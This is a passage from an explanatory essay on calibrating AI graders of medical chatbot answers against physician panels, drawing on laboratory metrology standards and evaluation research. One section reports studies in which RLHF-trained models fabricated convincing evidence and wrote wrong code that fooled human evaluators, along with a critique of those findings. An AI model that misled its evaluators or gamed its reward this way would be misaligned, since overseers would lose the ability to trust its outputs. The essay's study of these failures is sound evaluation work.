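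| 35 of 100 | −5 points | −23 to 13 | Inconclusive |
| 40 of 100 | 0 points | −18 to 18 | Inconclusive |

The last row is inconclusive even though the two rates are identical. If the true rate were 40% in both groups and the test showed no difference, the vendor would still need about 740 rejected answers of each kind to conclude that the items are commutable. Physicians reject one real answer in five, so they would have to label about 3,700 of them. A smaller test can only reveal badly unsuitable items. In a laboratory study, Linsinger and colleagues measured 42 patient samples, and all their results for cadmium and thallium were also inconclusive.

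A successful test is also valid only for a limited time. Deprez, Johansen and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch*, warn that a new batch of a material can behave differently even if its producer follows a similar process. They also advise against comparing each batch only with the one before, because small differences can add up. A vendor should therefore keep some of the original items for comparison and repeat the test when it changes the grader's model or prompt, or when a new chatbot makes different kinds of mistakes.

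The test still depends on the physicians, because only they have judged the real answers. If they and the grader both catch planted overdoses and both miss outdated guidelines, they could differ by the same amount on both sets, and the items would appear commutable. The vendor also can't run the test on outputs that experts can't judge reliably. A few real answers that it can check independently, for instance by looking up every dose in a current database, are more useful than a much larger set of planted errors, because they don't require assuming that artificial mistakes resemble real ones.

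## Setting a reference by agreement

A grader can use a database to check whether a chatbot gave the right dose, but no database lists the correct answer to "Should I worry about this headache?" Medical laboratories have a similar problem with many protein hormones, which have no primary standard, yet doctors order these tests every day and act on the results. Laboratories manage without a primary standard because they have agreed in writing on what to treat as the reference.

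### Six calibration hierarchies

ISO 17511:2020, the international standard on traceability for medical tests, describes six calibration hierarchies. Three lead back to the International System of Units (SI), and the other three don't. *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020* (Theodorsson, 2022) explains the hierarchies step by step.

| Hierarchy | Top of the chain | Leads to SI units? | Example |
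|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pure material and a reference procedure | Yes | Cholesterol |
| 2 | A reference procedure that defines the quantity | Yes | Enzyme activity |
| 3 | A reference procedure calibrated with one particular material | Yes | Glycated haemoglobin, a diabetes marker |
| 4 | A material with an agreed value | No | Many protein hormones |
| 5 | An agreed protocol for aligning existing tests | No | Thyroid-stimulating hormone |
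| 6 | One manufacturer's own material or procedure | No | A test that only one company sells |

Hierarchy 1 resembles the kilogram's chain. An institute weighs a pure substance, dissolves it in a weighed amount of solvent, and uses the solution to calibrate a reference procedure. That procedure assigns a value to pooled human plasma, which manufacturers use to calibrate their own tests. The other hierarchies rely more on agreement. For glycated haemoglobin, the reference procedure detects only a fragment of the molecule, so laboratories also had to agree to treat the fragment as representing the whole molecule.

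The vendor's 200 labels belong in the bottom row because they trace back only to physicians whom the vendor chose. For tests in this row, a manufacturer still has to document what its reference materials consist of, exactly what it measures for each clinical use, how it assigns values, and how it will keep replacement batches consistent. "Three physicians labelled 200 answers" covers very little of this. According to the companion standard ISO 21151, *In vitro diagnostic medical devices* (2020), results from different tests in this row may not be comparable with each other or with the limits in medical guidelines. A hospital that compares two chatbots, each graded against its own vendor's physicians, has the same problem.

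A documented traceability chain doesn't guarantee good results. JCTLM's *Database Newsletter* (2021), from the joint committee that lists approved references for laboratory medicine, mentions tests with claimed traceability that gave "highly discordant" results on patients' samples. The 2020 revision of ISO 17511 therefore caps the uncertainty of the final result at a level that suits its medical use. It also requires a study to confirm that the chain works for patients' samples.

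### Agreeing on a material

Fertility clinics measure anti-Müllerian hormone (AMH) to estimate how a patient will respond to ovarian stimulation. Laboratories commonly report it in nanograms per millilitre, but nobody is sure how the mass was originally assigned. Ferguson, Hockley and colleagues (2020) explain in *Establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent for anti-Mullerian hormone* that the developers of the first standards never published their method. Later manufacturers often adjusted their tests to match the market-leading test. A developer who tunes a new AI grader to reproduce the verdicts of a popular older one does much the same thing.

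To create a common reference, Ferguson and colleagues prepared 3,814 ampoules of freeze-dried AMH and asked seven laboratories to measure the contents. The sixteen valid sets of results gave estimates from 282 to 1,157 nanograms per ampoule. A robust average was 489, which a World Health Organization (WHO) committee adopted as the official value until someone develops a suitable physical method. The ordinary average was 511, with a 95% interval from 426 to 612. That interval doesn't account for any error the tests share.

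The laboratories also received a disguised ampoule with about half as much AMH. Their estimates of its content varied by 45%, but their estimates of the *ratio* between the two ampoules varied by only 12%. So the tests differed mostly in scale, which an agreed value can in principle correct.

However, the fix often wouldn't have worked for patients' samples. The ampoules were commutable for only 6 of the 16 methods and partly commutable for another 3. One method read the ampoule at about 2.2 times the consensus value but read patients' samples only about 11% above it. If the manufacturer had recalibrated that test to read the ampoule as 489, patients' results would have fallen to about half the consensus. Because of such cases, the committee refused to make the material a full International Standard. It became a "reference reagent", which laboratories can use to investigate how tests perform.

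### Agreeing on a procedure

Engineers define Rockwell hardness entirely by a procedure. In the Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into a piece of steel with a force of about 98 newtons, raises the force to about 1,471 newtons, and then returns to the smaller force. If the cone now sits *h* millimetres deeper than it did at the start, the hardness is

HRC = 100 − *h*/0.002

so a depth of 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60. A blunter cone or a longer press would give a different number. Nobody could say which number was closer to the steel's real hardness, because Rockwell hardness means nothing beyond the result of the test. Standards therefore fix the shape of the cone, the forces and the timing, which laboratories can check with traceable instruments.

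Enzyme activity is similar. Enzymes react at different speeds under different conditions, so the reference procedure is part of the definition of what laboratories measure. Theodorsson writes that the procedure must specify the equipment, reagents, reaction conditions and calculation in enough detail for any qualified laboratory to reproduce it.

A protocol for physicians can fix the rubric, the information on the screen and the rule for resolving disagreements, but another hospital that follows it will have to use different physicians. If their verdicts differ from the first group's, the protocol hasn't fully defined "acceptable". Whoever maintains the protocol can then tighten it or acknowledge that the reference is a particular group of people.

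### Agreeing on a protocol

Some substances have neither a reference procedure nor a material with an agreed value. For these, manufacturers can still align their tests with each other. The requirements in ISO 21151 amount to roughly these steps:

1. Define the quantity, and state how closely different tests must agree.
2. Decide which tests to include.
3. Obtain reference materials and have every participant measure them.
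4. Assign a single value to each material.
5. Have each manufacturer adjust its own calibration to fit the assigned values.
6. Assign values to control materials, and check that the adjustment worked.
7. Maintain the agreement over time, and provide a way for new tests to join.

Suppose tests A, B and C each measure two pools of patients' serum, and the participants assign each pool the average of the three readings. Test D joins a year later. All figures are invented.

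| Test | Low pool (assigned 2.0) | High pool (assigned 10.0) | Adjustment | New patient, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 8.0 | Multiply by 1.25 | 4.0 → 5.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 10.0 | None | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| C | 2.4 | 12.0 | Divide by 1.2 | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| D | 3.0 | 9.0 | Subtract 1.5, then multiply by 4/3 | 5.25 → 5.0 |

The patient now gets the same result everywhere, and a doctor can apply one guideline to all four tests, but the true concentration could still be 4 or 7. The table also makes the adjustment look more reliable than it is, because a straight line always fits two points exactly. Only testing samples from more patients can show whether the tests agree on anything besides the two pools.

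### Anchor papers in examinations

Examination boards have to make agreements of this kind about human judgement. A rubric may say that an essay scoring 4 out of 6 has "a clear argument with some lapses", which two teachers can easily interpret differently. Boards therefore commonly have senior markers read a sample of essays, agree on a score for each, and choose a few to illustrate every level. These anchor papers define each score by example, usually with notes explaining why the essay earned it.

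Markers study the anchor papers and then have to score a practice set accurately before they start. During marking, the board can mix in more essays with agreed scores, without telling markers which ones they are. It can detect a marker who has become stricter by comparing their scores on these essays with the agreed ones. Boards that reuse some essays in later years can also check whether the marking team as a whole has become stricter or more lenient.

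*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested a similar approach on AI graders. Twelve models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The models' marks all correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. A school that chose a grader by correlation could easily have failed many students by accident. Calibrating a grader on 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. In the worst case, wrongful fails at a pass mark dropped from 56% to 10%. The graders still disagreed about individual essays, and averaging repeated marks from one grader made its scores more stable but not more accurate.

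The human marks came from online essay-correction platforms, which gave one set of scores per essay and no information about the marker. Calibrating a grader on these marks brings its scores closer to those of an unknown marker. An examination board's anchor papers are more useful in this respect because someone who disputes a score can ask the committee for its reasons.

### Thermometers before there was a correct thermometer

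The people who built the first thermometers had nothing reliable to check them against. To test whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they already needed a way to measure temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how they escaped this circle.

People first judged temperature by sensation. If a liquid rose in a tube when things felt hotter, it was probably responding to temperature. Once people had such an instrument, they could use it to correct the sensations that had given them reason to trust it. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, but the instrument gives a single reading.

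To put numbers on the tube, experimenters needed fixed temperatures, such as the boiling point of water. The boiling point turned out to vary with air pressure and with the vessel, and careful experimenters could heat water well past it without the water boiling. In the 1770s a committee of the Royal Society recommended using the temperature of the steam above the water instead, which was much steadier. So experimenters had to correct the fixed point as well, even though their thermometers depended on it.

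Thermometers that agreed at the fixed points could still disagree between and beyond them. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without assuming that any was correct, by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave noticeably different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed much better. This didn't prove that air thermometers were right, but it was a good reason to distrust mercury ones. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration, in which people adopt an imperfect standard, use it to learn more, and then correct it with what they have learned.

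Regnault's test is easy to apply to panels. Two panels recruited and instructed in the same way should agree with each other before anyone uses either to check a grader. The two groups of physicians in *ClinConsensus* had an average macro-F1 of 0.772, which is not very encouraging, although one group was more senior than the other.

### An agreed reference for graders

According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

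An independent organiser would keep a fixed anchor set of, say, 400 real, labelled chatbot answers. Vendors would submit their graders and get back error rates without seeing the answers, so nobody could train a grader on them. The organiser would also need a few newly labelled answers each round. If a grader did much better on the anchors than on these, the anchors would probably have leaked.

The anchors have to resemble the outputs that the grader will judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared versions of graders that score research proposals. Scores from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 fell on different sides of a cut-off for 12.5% of the 48 anchors but for 33% of a larger pool, so the anchors understated the disagreement. With two versions of Gemma, the anchors overstated the difference. The newer version was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but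 by only 0.11 on the pool.

The reference also needs a named panel and a written protocol that covers every step from recruiting the physicians to resolving split votes. The organiser would publish the individual votes along with its error rates.

Both the grader and the panel can change over time, and the anchors can reveal a change in either. *Calibration* (Sonntag and Loh, 2023) describes a Norwegian study in which blood glucose seemed to rise over more than seven years, both in people presumed healthy and in people with diabetes. The apparent rise came from uncorrected changes between batches of the manufacturer's reagent. Similarly, when a developer updates its grader, a chatbot can seem to get better or worse when it hasn't changed. In Sunkavalli's study, one model update would have made students' writing appear to decline by 133 points, and calibrating on anchor essays reduced the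 apparent decline to about zero.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors, which are outputs with fixed human labels, to tell the two explanations apart. The grader re-scores the anchors at regular intervals while scoring new outputs, and the system tracks the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels. A worse chatbot can't affect the anchors, so if the gap changes, the grader has changed. This method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and correctly attributed the change to a stricter prompt in 110 of 120. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each repetition gives another chance of error.

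The right response depends on how the grader changed. If it has become uniformly harsher or more lenient, Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating it. If it now ranks outputs differently, earlier outputs need new scores, since no formula can recover the new order from the old scores. If it can no longer tell outputs apart, it is no longer fit for use. After an update, Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote a different justification for each. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls to the new grader are enough for a diagnosis, but they chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the procedure needs more testing.

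Li's human labels are frozen, so they can't show whether the panel has changed. The organiser would therefore mix some anchors into the panel's ordinary work every few months. Suppose the panel relabels 200 randomly chosen anchors and changes 20 labels. If about ten change in each direction, the panel is inconsistent but no more lenient or strict overall. If 18 of the 20 change from "reject" to "accept", the panel has become more lenient by about eight percentage points. A split that uneven would arise by chance about once in 2,500 times.

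Comparing independent panels would show how much the labels depend on who is on the panel. Suppose five panels follow the same protocol on the same 400 answers and accept 74%, 76%, 77%, 80% and 83%. The standard deviation is 3.5 points, although five panels give only a rough estimate. Different organisations should recruit the panels. Sonntag and Loh warn that control materials from the same source as the calibrator can hide a calibration error, and a second panel from the same hospital as the first could likewise hide an error in the labels.

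The organiser would also need a rule for replacing the anchors when they leak, when guidelines change or when chatbots start to produce different kinds of answers. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies* (Shibeeb, 2026) proposes such a rule for blood tests that look for tumour DNA. Before switching methods, the laboratory runs the old and new ones in parallel on samples that include many borderline cases. Depending on how the results compare, it keeps its decision threshold, changes it or publishes a conversion. The organiser could do the same by comparing the old and new anchor sets on a batch of borderline answers.

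Whoever replaces a reference set should also compare each new set with the original, as with new batches of a laboratory material. If each set is compared only with its predecessor, and every comparison adds an independent error of 2 points, the ninth replacement will be uncertain by 2 × √9 = 6 points relative to the original. A direct comparison would keep this at 2. Reporting guidance for developers is starting to cover replacement. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for graders, includes the model's version and access date, and any plans to maintain or retire an evaluation that changes over time.

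### What the calibration could state

With this reference, the vendor could replace "80% of the answers are medically acceptable" with a statement of the form "agreement with panel P under protocol Q, on outputs of type T, with uncertainty *u*". The uncertainty includes 5.0 points for calibrating on 200 answers (from the earlier calculation), 3.5 points from the comparison of panels, and an invented allowance of 2.0 points for drift.

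| Source | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Calibrating the grader on 200 labelled answers | 5.0 points |
| Differences between panels under the same protocol | 3.5 points |
| Change in the panel since it labelled the anchors | 2.0 points |
| Combined | 6.4 points |

The full statement might read:

> A panel of three physicians, recruited and instructed under protocol Q, would accept an estimated 73% of the chatbot's answers to adults' questions about common illnesses. The standard uncertainty is 6.4 percentage points. The estimate comes from version 3 of the grader and version 2 of the anchor set. It does not cover questions about children or pregnancy.

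If the vendor limited its claim to one particular panel, it could leave out the 3.5 points, and the uncertainty would fall to 5.4. But that claim would be less useful to a hospital with no special reason to trust those three people.

*A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) describes ISO 33406:2024, a standard for references that are categories instead of quantities. Under the standard, a producer that assigns a category by comparison with reference data or another reference material should identify that data or material in the documents. By the same rule, the documents for a reference label would list its panel, protocol and anchor set.

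The hospital would still have to decide whether an uncertainty of 6.4 points is small enough, as ISO 17511 requires for medical tests. The 95% interval runs from about 60% to 86%, which is too wide for most decisions. Labelling more answers would reduce the uncertainty, but not below 4.0 points if the other two sources of uncertainty stayed the same. To go lower, the organiser would have to improve the protocol until panels agreed more closely.

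### Comparable results and shared mistakes

The strongest practical argument for an agreed reference is that it makes results comparable. If two vendors report 73% and 81% against the same anchors, panel and protocol, the hospital can at least ask whether the difference exceeds the uncertainty. At present, each vendor could be defining "acceptable" differently.

The source of a dispute also becomes easier to find. Suppose the hospital's own physicians accept only 60% of the chatbot's answers, while the vendor stated 73%. The organiser can ask the physicians to label some of the anchors. If they are stricter than panel P on the same answers, the parties can use those answers to find out whether they disagree about the medicine or the rubric. If the two groups agree on the anchors, the gap is more likely to come from the grader or the mix of questions the hospital's patients ask.

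Everyone can agree on a wrong value. The AMH ampoule's content was set at 489 nanograms by decision, and nobody knows the actual mass of AMH in it. A convention can even make an error impossible to express. Over about a century, the official copies of the international prototype kilogram came to differ from it by roughly 50 micrograms, but the prototype was still exactly one kilogram by definition.

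An agreed reference can also spread a mistake. If three vendors all use panel P and it has missed a change in a dosing guideline, their results will agree, whereas if they used separate panels and only one had missed the change, their results would differ and somebody might ask why. Shared biases can be expensive. Sonntag and Loh cite an estimate that biases of 0.1 to 0.5 mg/dL in calcium tests, affecting about 3.55 million American patients a year, could cost between $60 million and $199 million annually.

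Defenders of conventions can reply that people test and revise them. Experimenters replaced boiling water with steam, and metrologists replaced the prototype kilogram with the Planck constant. The WHO committee has said what would lead it to reconsider the 489. In the same way, the organiser could check panel P's verdicts on doses against a current database. If the panel had accepted a fifth of the wrong doses, the organiser could correct those labels and require physicians to look up every dose in future.

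This reply is convincing for doses but weaker for much other advice. Thermometers could be tested against one another and against many physical regularities. But whether a chatbot should have sent someone with mild chest pain to hospital depends partly on how much risk is tolerable, and patients' recoveries are a poor check on such advice. Errors in the convention for such answers might go uncorrected for a long time.

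People also come to rely on a convention, which makes it hard to change even after someone finds an error in it. Results from one company's AMH test are used in a formula for the dose of a fertility drug, so recalibrating the test could change patients' doses. Similarly, a vendor whose hospital contract required "at least 75% under protocol Q" would have a reason to defend protocol Q. The organiser could reduce this problem by announcing in advance which findings would lead it to change the labels, and by reporting results under both the old and new versions for a while after each change.

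## Grading outputs that experts cannot reliably judge

An organiser that knows how often panel P accepts bad answers can correct for it. The correction assumes that the panel will judge the next chatbot's answers as well as it judged the last one's. That assumption becomes hard to defend once a chatbot matches the physicians' medical knowledge, because its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones physicians find hardest to spot.

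### Error rates that depend on the output

Fiedler found that a grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades, and the same can happen with people. Suppose physicians grade answers from an old chatbot and a new one. For either chatbot, they accept 90% of good answers, 10% of bad answers with an obvious mistake, such as a missing warning, and 60% of bad answers with a subtle one, such as a misread clinical trial. If 90% of the old chatbot's bad answers have obvious mistakes, the physicians accept 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%, or 15%, of its bad answers. If only 20% of the new chatbot's bad answers have obvious mistakes, they accept 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60%, or 50%, of them.

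If the vendor corrects both sets of verdicts with the error rates from the old chatbot, it gets:

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True share acceptable | 80% | 90% |
| Physicians accept | 75% | 86% |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 80% | 95% |

The share of bad answers actually fell from 20% to 10%, but the vendor reports a fall from 20% to 5%, even though no physician has become less skilled.

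*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that lets a grader's error rates vary between groups of outputs. A vendor could apply this version to physicians if it had verified bad answers with easily found mistakes and others with subtle ones. Answers with subtle mistakes are hard to collect, because an answer enters the verified set only after someone has found its mistake. The set will therefore contain too many easily found mistakes, and the physicians will look more accurate on it than they are on the new chatbot's answers.

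*EuroExec* (2026) found that frontier models still fall short of experts on decision tasks for European executives. It also warns that a different group of evaluators would produce different results, and that adding newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable.

On some easier tasks, the labels may contain more mistakes than the graders make. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two graders, JEV and GPT-6, on 240 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting fabricated content. JEV matched the benchmark's labels 87.5% of the time and GPT-6 86.7%. Replacing 28 labels with human reviewers' decisive verdicts raised the scores to 95.8% and 98.3%, putting GPT-6 ahead. GPT-6 gained 28 answers, so if the reviewers were right, 28 of its 32 apparent mistakes were label errors. However, the reviewers checked only a selected part of the sample, and the paper presents the result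 as a sensitivity analysis. The check could have missed wrong labels that both graders had reproduced.

### Outputs that are hard to check and outputs that persuade

Experts may be unable to judge an output because checking it takes too much work. A physician who gets a 40-page treatment review and 20 minutes may not know whether it is sound. If she says so, or if her colleagues guess differently, the vendor can see that the label is doubtful. A wrong output can also persuade experts that it is right. Three persuaded physicians will agree with each other and feel confident, so the vendor gets no sign that the label is wrong.

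*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong outputs more persuasive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a "reward model" to predict people's ratings, then trains a language model to score well on it. The researchers used versions of this process to train two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after the training. Readers with no time limit provided the correct verdicts for the answers, and a benchmark's tests provided them for the programs.

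| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of ratings on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, the evaluators approved more of their outputs, although the outputs were correct only slightly more often. On the question-answering task, the evaluators were also fully confident in more of their wrong judgments. The trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could still pass every test the evaluators thought of.

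In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the training. The reward models for the question task were not given the passages, so they could not identify which answers were correct. The model in training was given passages cut so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% no longer contained the information needed to answer. Training could therefore teach it to sound right but hardly to answer correctly. In the one setting they rebuilt, Chandna and colleagues restored the passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign of the model gaming its reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the gaming did not return. So the original result seems to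 depend on details of the set-up, and the effect of ordinary training could be much smaller.

They did not repeat the human study, and its measurements are still useful for calibration. The false-acceptance rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Using the 41% measured on the earlier outputs for the later ones would have underestimated the rate by 24 percentage points, whatever made the later outputs more convincing.

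*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on persuasion. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did (95% interval from 3.1 to 6.1). Coaching the debaters did not close the gap. But an AI limited to human message lengths and typing speeds did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, from −1.7 to 1.6). In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

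This bears on grading only indirectly. Policy questions have no answer key, so changing someone's mind isn't necessarily misleading them. The AI was also trying to persuade members of the public in a live conversation, while a physician reads a finished answer and can look things up. The AI seems to have had the advantage because it supplied more information faster, with replies averaging 294 words compared with the debaters' 54. That is more relevant to grading, because a physician who gets a long answer full of specific claims may likewise approve it without checking most of them.

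*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that adjusting grades for length to remove such effects can backfire. On a set of summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced a grader's success at finding the best ones from 0.52 to 0.43. Longer summaries may really be better, or length may impress the human raters too, and the human scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

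### A limit on how many labels a grader can save

If expert labels become less reliable and more expensive, a vendor may hope to replace most of them with a grader's verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many true labels a grader can replace. In its setup, an evaluator wants an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) of the share of a model's outputs that are acceptable. The evaluator has true labels for a random sample of outputs and a grader's verdicts on as many outputs as they like, and each label or verdict is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". If the grader's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the share of acceptable outputs, the grader can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half.

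The proof has two steps. The first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates. It shows that no unbiased method can beat a tuned form of prediction-powered inference, which gives the grader's verdicts more weight when they are more informative. For the same precision as a direct audit, this method needs at least a fraction

1 − *ρ*²

of the labels, where *ρ* is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels. The second step shows that *ρ*² cannot exceed ½ when the grader is right no more often than the model.

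If 5 of 100 answers are bad and a grader is right 95% of the time, it makes 5 mistakes. At best, it rejects all 5 bad answers but also 5 good ones, so half its rejections are wrong.

| Grader, right on 95 of 100 answers | *ρ*² | Labels needed, compared with a direct audit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects 3 of the 5 bad answers and 3 good ones | 0.27 | 73% |
| Rejects all 5 bad answers and 5 good ones | 0.47 | 53% |

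The same reasoning gives a looser limit for better graders. If a grader makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the method can cut the number of labels needed to a quarter at best. Dorner and colleagues also compared models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and found that the possible saving exceeded half only when leading 2024 models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It never exceeded half on MT-Bench, where they used GPT-4's choices between chatbot replies in place of experts' choices.

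The limit doesn't apply to tasks that are much easier to check than to do, because a grader can be right more often than the model on those tasks. Choosing which outputs to label, instead of sampling at random, may also help. An evaluator who accepts a small bias could also use fewer labels, but would need some other reason to believe the bias is small.

The theorem assumes that the labels are true. If they come from fallible experts, the grader can at best halve the number of labels needed to estimate how often those experts would accept an output. The physicians accept 86% of the new chatbot's answers although 90% are acceptable, so an estimate based on their labels is four points too low on average. With 200 labels, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the typical total error is √(4² + 2.5²), or 4.7 points. A grader worth another 200 labels would reduce the total error only to about 4.4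 points.

Expert panels face the same limit when an evaluator uses their verdicts as a cheap substitute for verified labels. Dorner and colleagues make this point about crowdworkers, but the mathematics applies to any raters. The physicians judge 86% of the new chatbot's answers correctly, which is less than the share of its answers that are acceptable, 90%. Estimating that 90% with a standard error of 2 percentage points would take 225 verified labels. Even with unlimited verdicts from these physicians, it would still take about 198. The limit becomes harder for any panel to escape as chatbots improve. If 98% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable, the panel has to judge more than 98% of them correctly.

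### More time and better tools

Giving experts more time and better tools should help most with outputs that are hard to check. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, evaluators had only three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. The correct answers came from people without a time limit, so the evaluators probably made at least some of their mistakes because they were rushed.

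The programming evaluators could run the code on inputs of their choice, while about 34 tests per problem established whether each program was correct. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs. Running the code could reveal only the errors that their own tests triggered. A formal proof checker doesn't depend on a choice of tests, but someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original.

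These experiments didn't vary the time limit, so they can't show how much more time would improve a panel's labels. The vendor could find out by randomly assigning physicians ten minutes or an hour to judge answers that have already been checked for mistakes. If the physicians with an hour still accept most of the subtle mistakes, the extra time isn't enough.

### Critiques and debate

A model can also help experts by listing possible flaws in an output. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model trained to do this for code. It was tested partly on programs in which people had planted bugs, so those bugs were known in advance. The model caught more of them than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

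False alarms can make experts' overall acceptance rate less accurate even when critiques help them catch more bad answers. If critiques led the physicians to reject 80% of the new chatbot's bad answers, up from 50%, but also 15% of its good answers, up from 10%, the physicians would accept 78.5% of all answers. That is further from the true share of good answers, 90%, than the 86% they accepted unaided. The vendor would have to measure the assisted panel's error rates separately, since the old ones are for physicians working without help.

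In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. The correct answers were known here too, because other people had read the stories.

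It is unclear how far this result extends to medical advice. The judges could not read the text themselves, but the debaters could quote it to them, and a tool verified the quotations. A physician may have every relevant text and still miss the mistake in a subtle answer. Both experiments also used models that are now more than two years old. Wen and colleagues noted at the time that researchers had seldom tested such methods on misleading errors, which matter most when outputs are persuasive.

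### When the assistant resembles the grader

If a model helps experts label the outputs used to calibrate other models, its mistakes can enter the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an extreme case and acknowledges it as a weakness. Human experts scored 15 of its 54 reference items on code quality, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Most of the reported agreement was therefore with a model's labels. All the agents and graders also came from a single model family.

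Assistance can make experts' labels more accurate while making the grader's calibration less accurate. Suppose a grader accepts 30 of 100 bad answers. Physicians working alone accept 50, including 15 of those 30. The vendor then gives the physicians a critic from the grader's model family, which flags exactly the 70 bad answers that the grader rejects. The physicians now reject all 70 but still accept the 15 that they and the grader both missed.

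| | Physicians alone | Physicians with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers the physicians accept | 50 | 15 |
| Bad answers the physicians reject | 50 | 85 |
| Of those rejected, the grader accepts | 15 | 15 |
| Grader's apparent false-acceptance rate | 30% | 18% |

The grader's true rate is 30%. The table leaves out good answers, which would complicate the figures without changing the point. Without the critic, the physicians made more mistakes, but these were unrelated to the grader's, so the estimate was right. The critic removed only the mistakes that the grader didn't share.

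The circularity is less of a problem when experts can check the critic's claims. If the critic claims that a dose exceeds the maximum in a drug database, the physician can look up the dose and base the label on the database. A criticism such as "the reasoning is unconvincing" is harder to check, and the physician may simply adopt the critic's judgment. The critic can also leave mistakes unmentioned, and physicians who have come to rely on it may stop looking for others. The vendor could use a critic from another developer, although graders from different developers also share many errors. It could also have physicians label a random part of the calibration set without the critic and see whether the grader's apparent error rates change.

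### Consistency checks

Some mistakes can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for sets of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, if a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

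They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling cannot change who is winning, but it changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. Searching deliberately for bad cases found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Language models were much less consistent:

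| Rule for forecasts | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question must not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals must not go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In the first row, a strong violation means that the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%, so at least one must be off by more than 10 points. GPT-4 did this on 19 of 175 pairs, so at least 19 of its 350 forecasts were off by that much. No expert had to judge the forecasts to establish this.

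The true number could be far higher, because a model can be consistently wrong. Fluri and colleagues chose tasks where the truth was unavailable, so their results do not measure accuracy, and they warn that passing the checks does not show a model is reliable. Passing one check may not predict passing another. When they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite, strong violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose to 17.3%. Training a model to pass a fixed set of checks could therefore make those checks less informative without making the model much more accurate.

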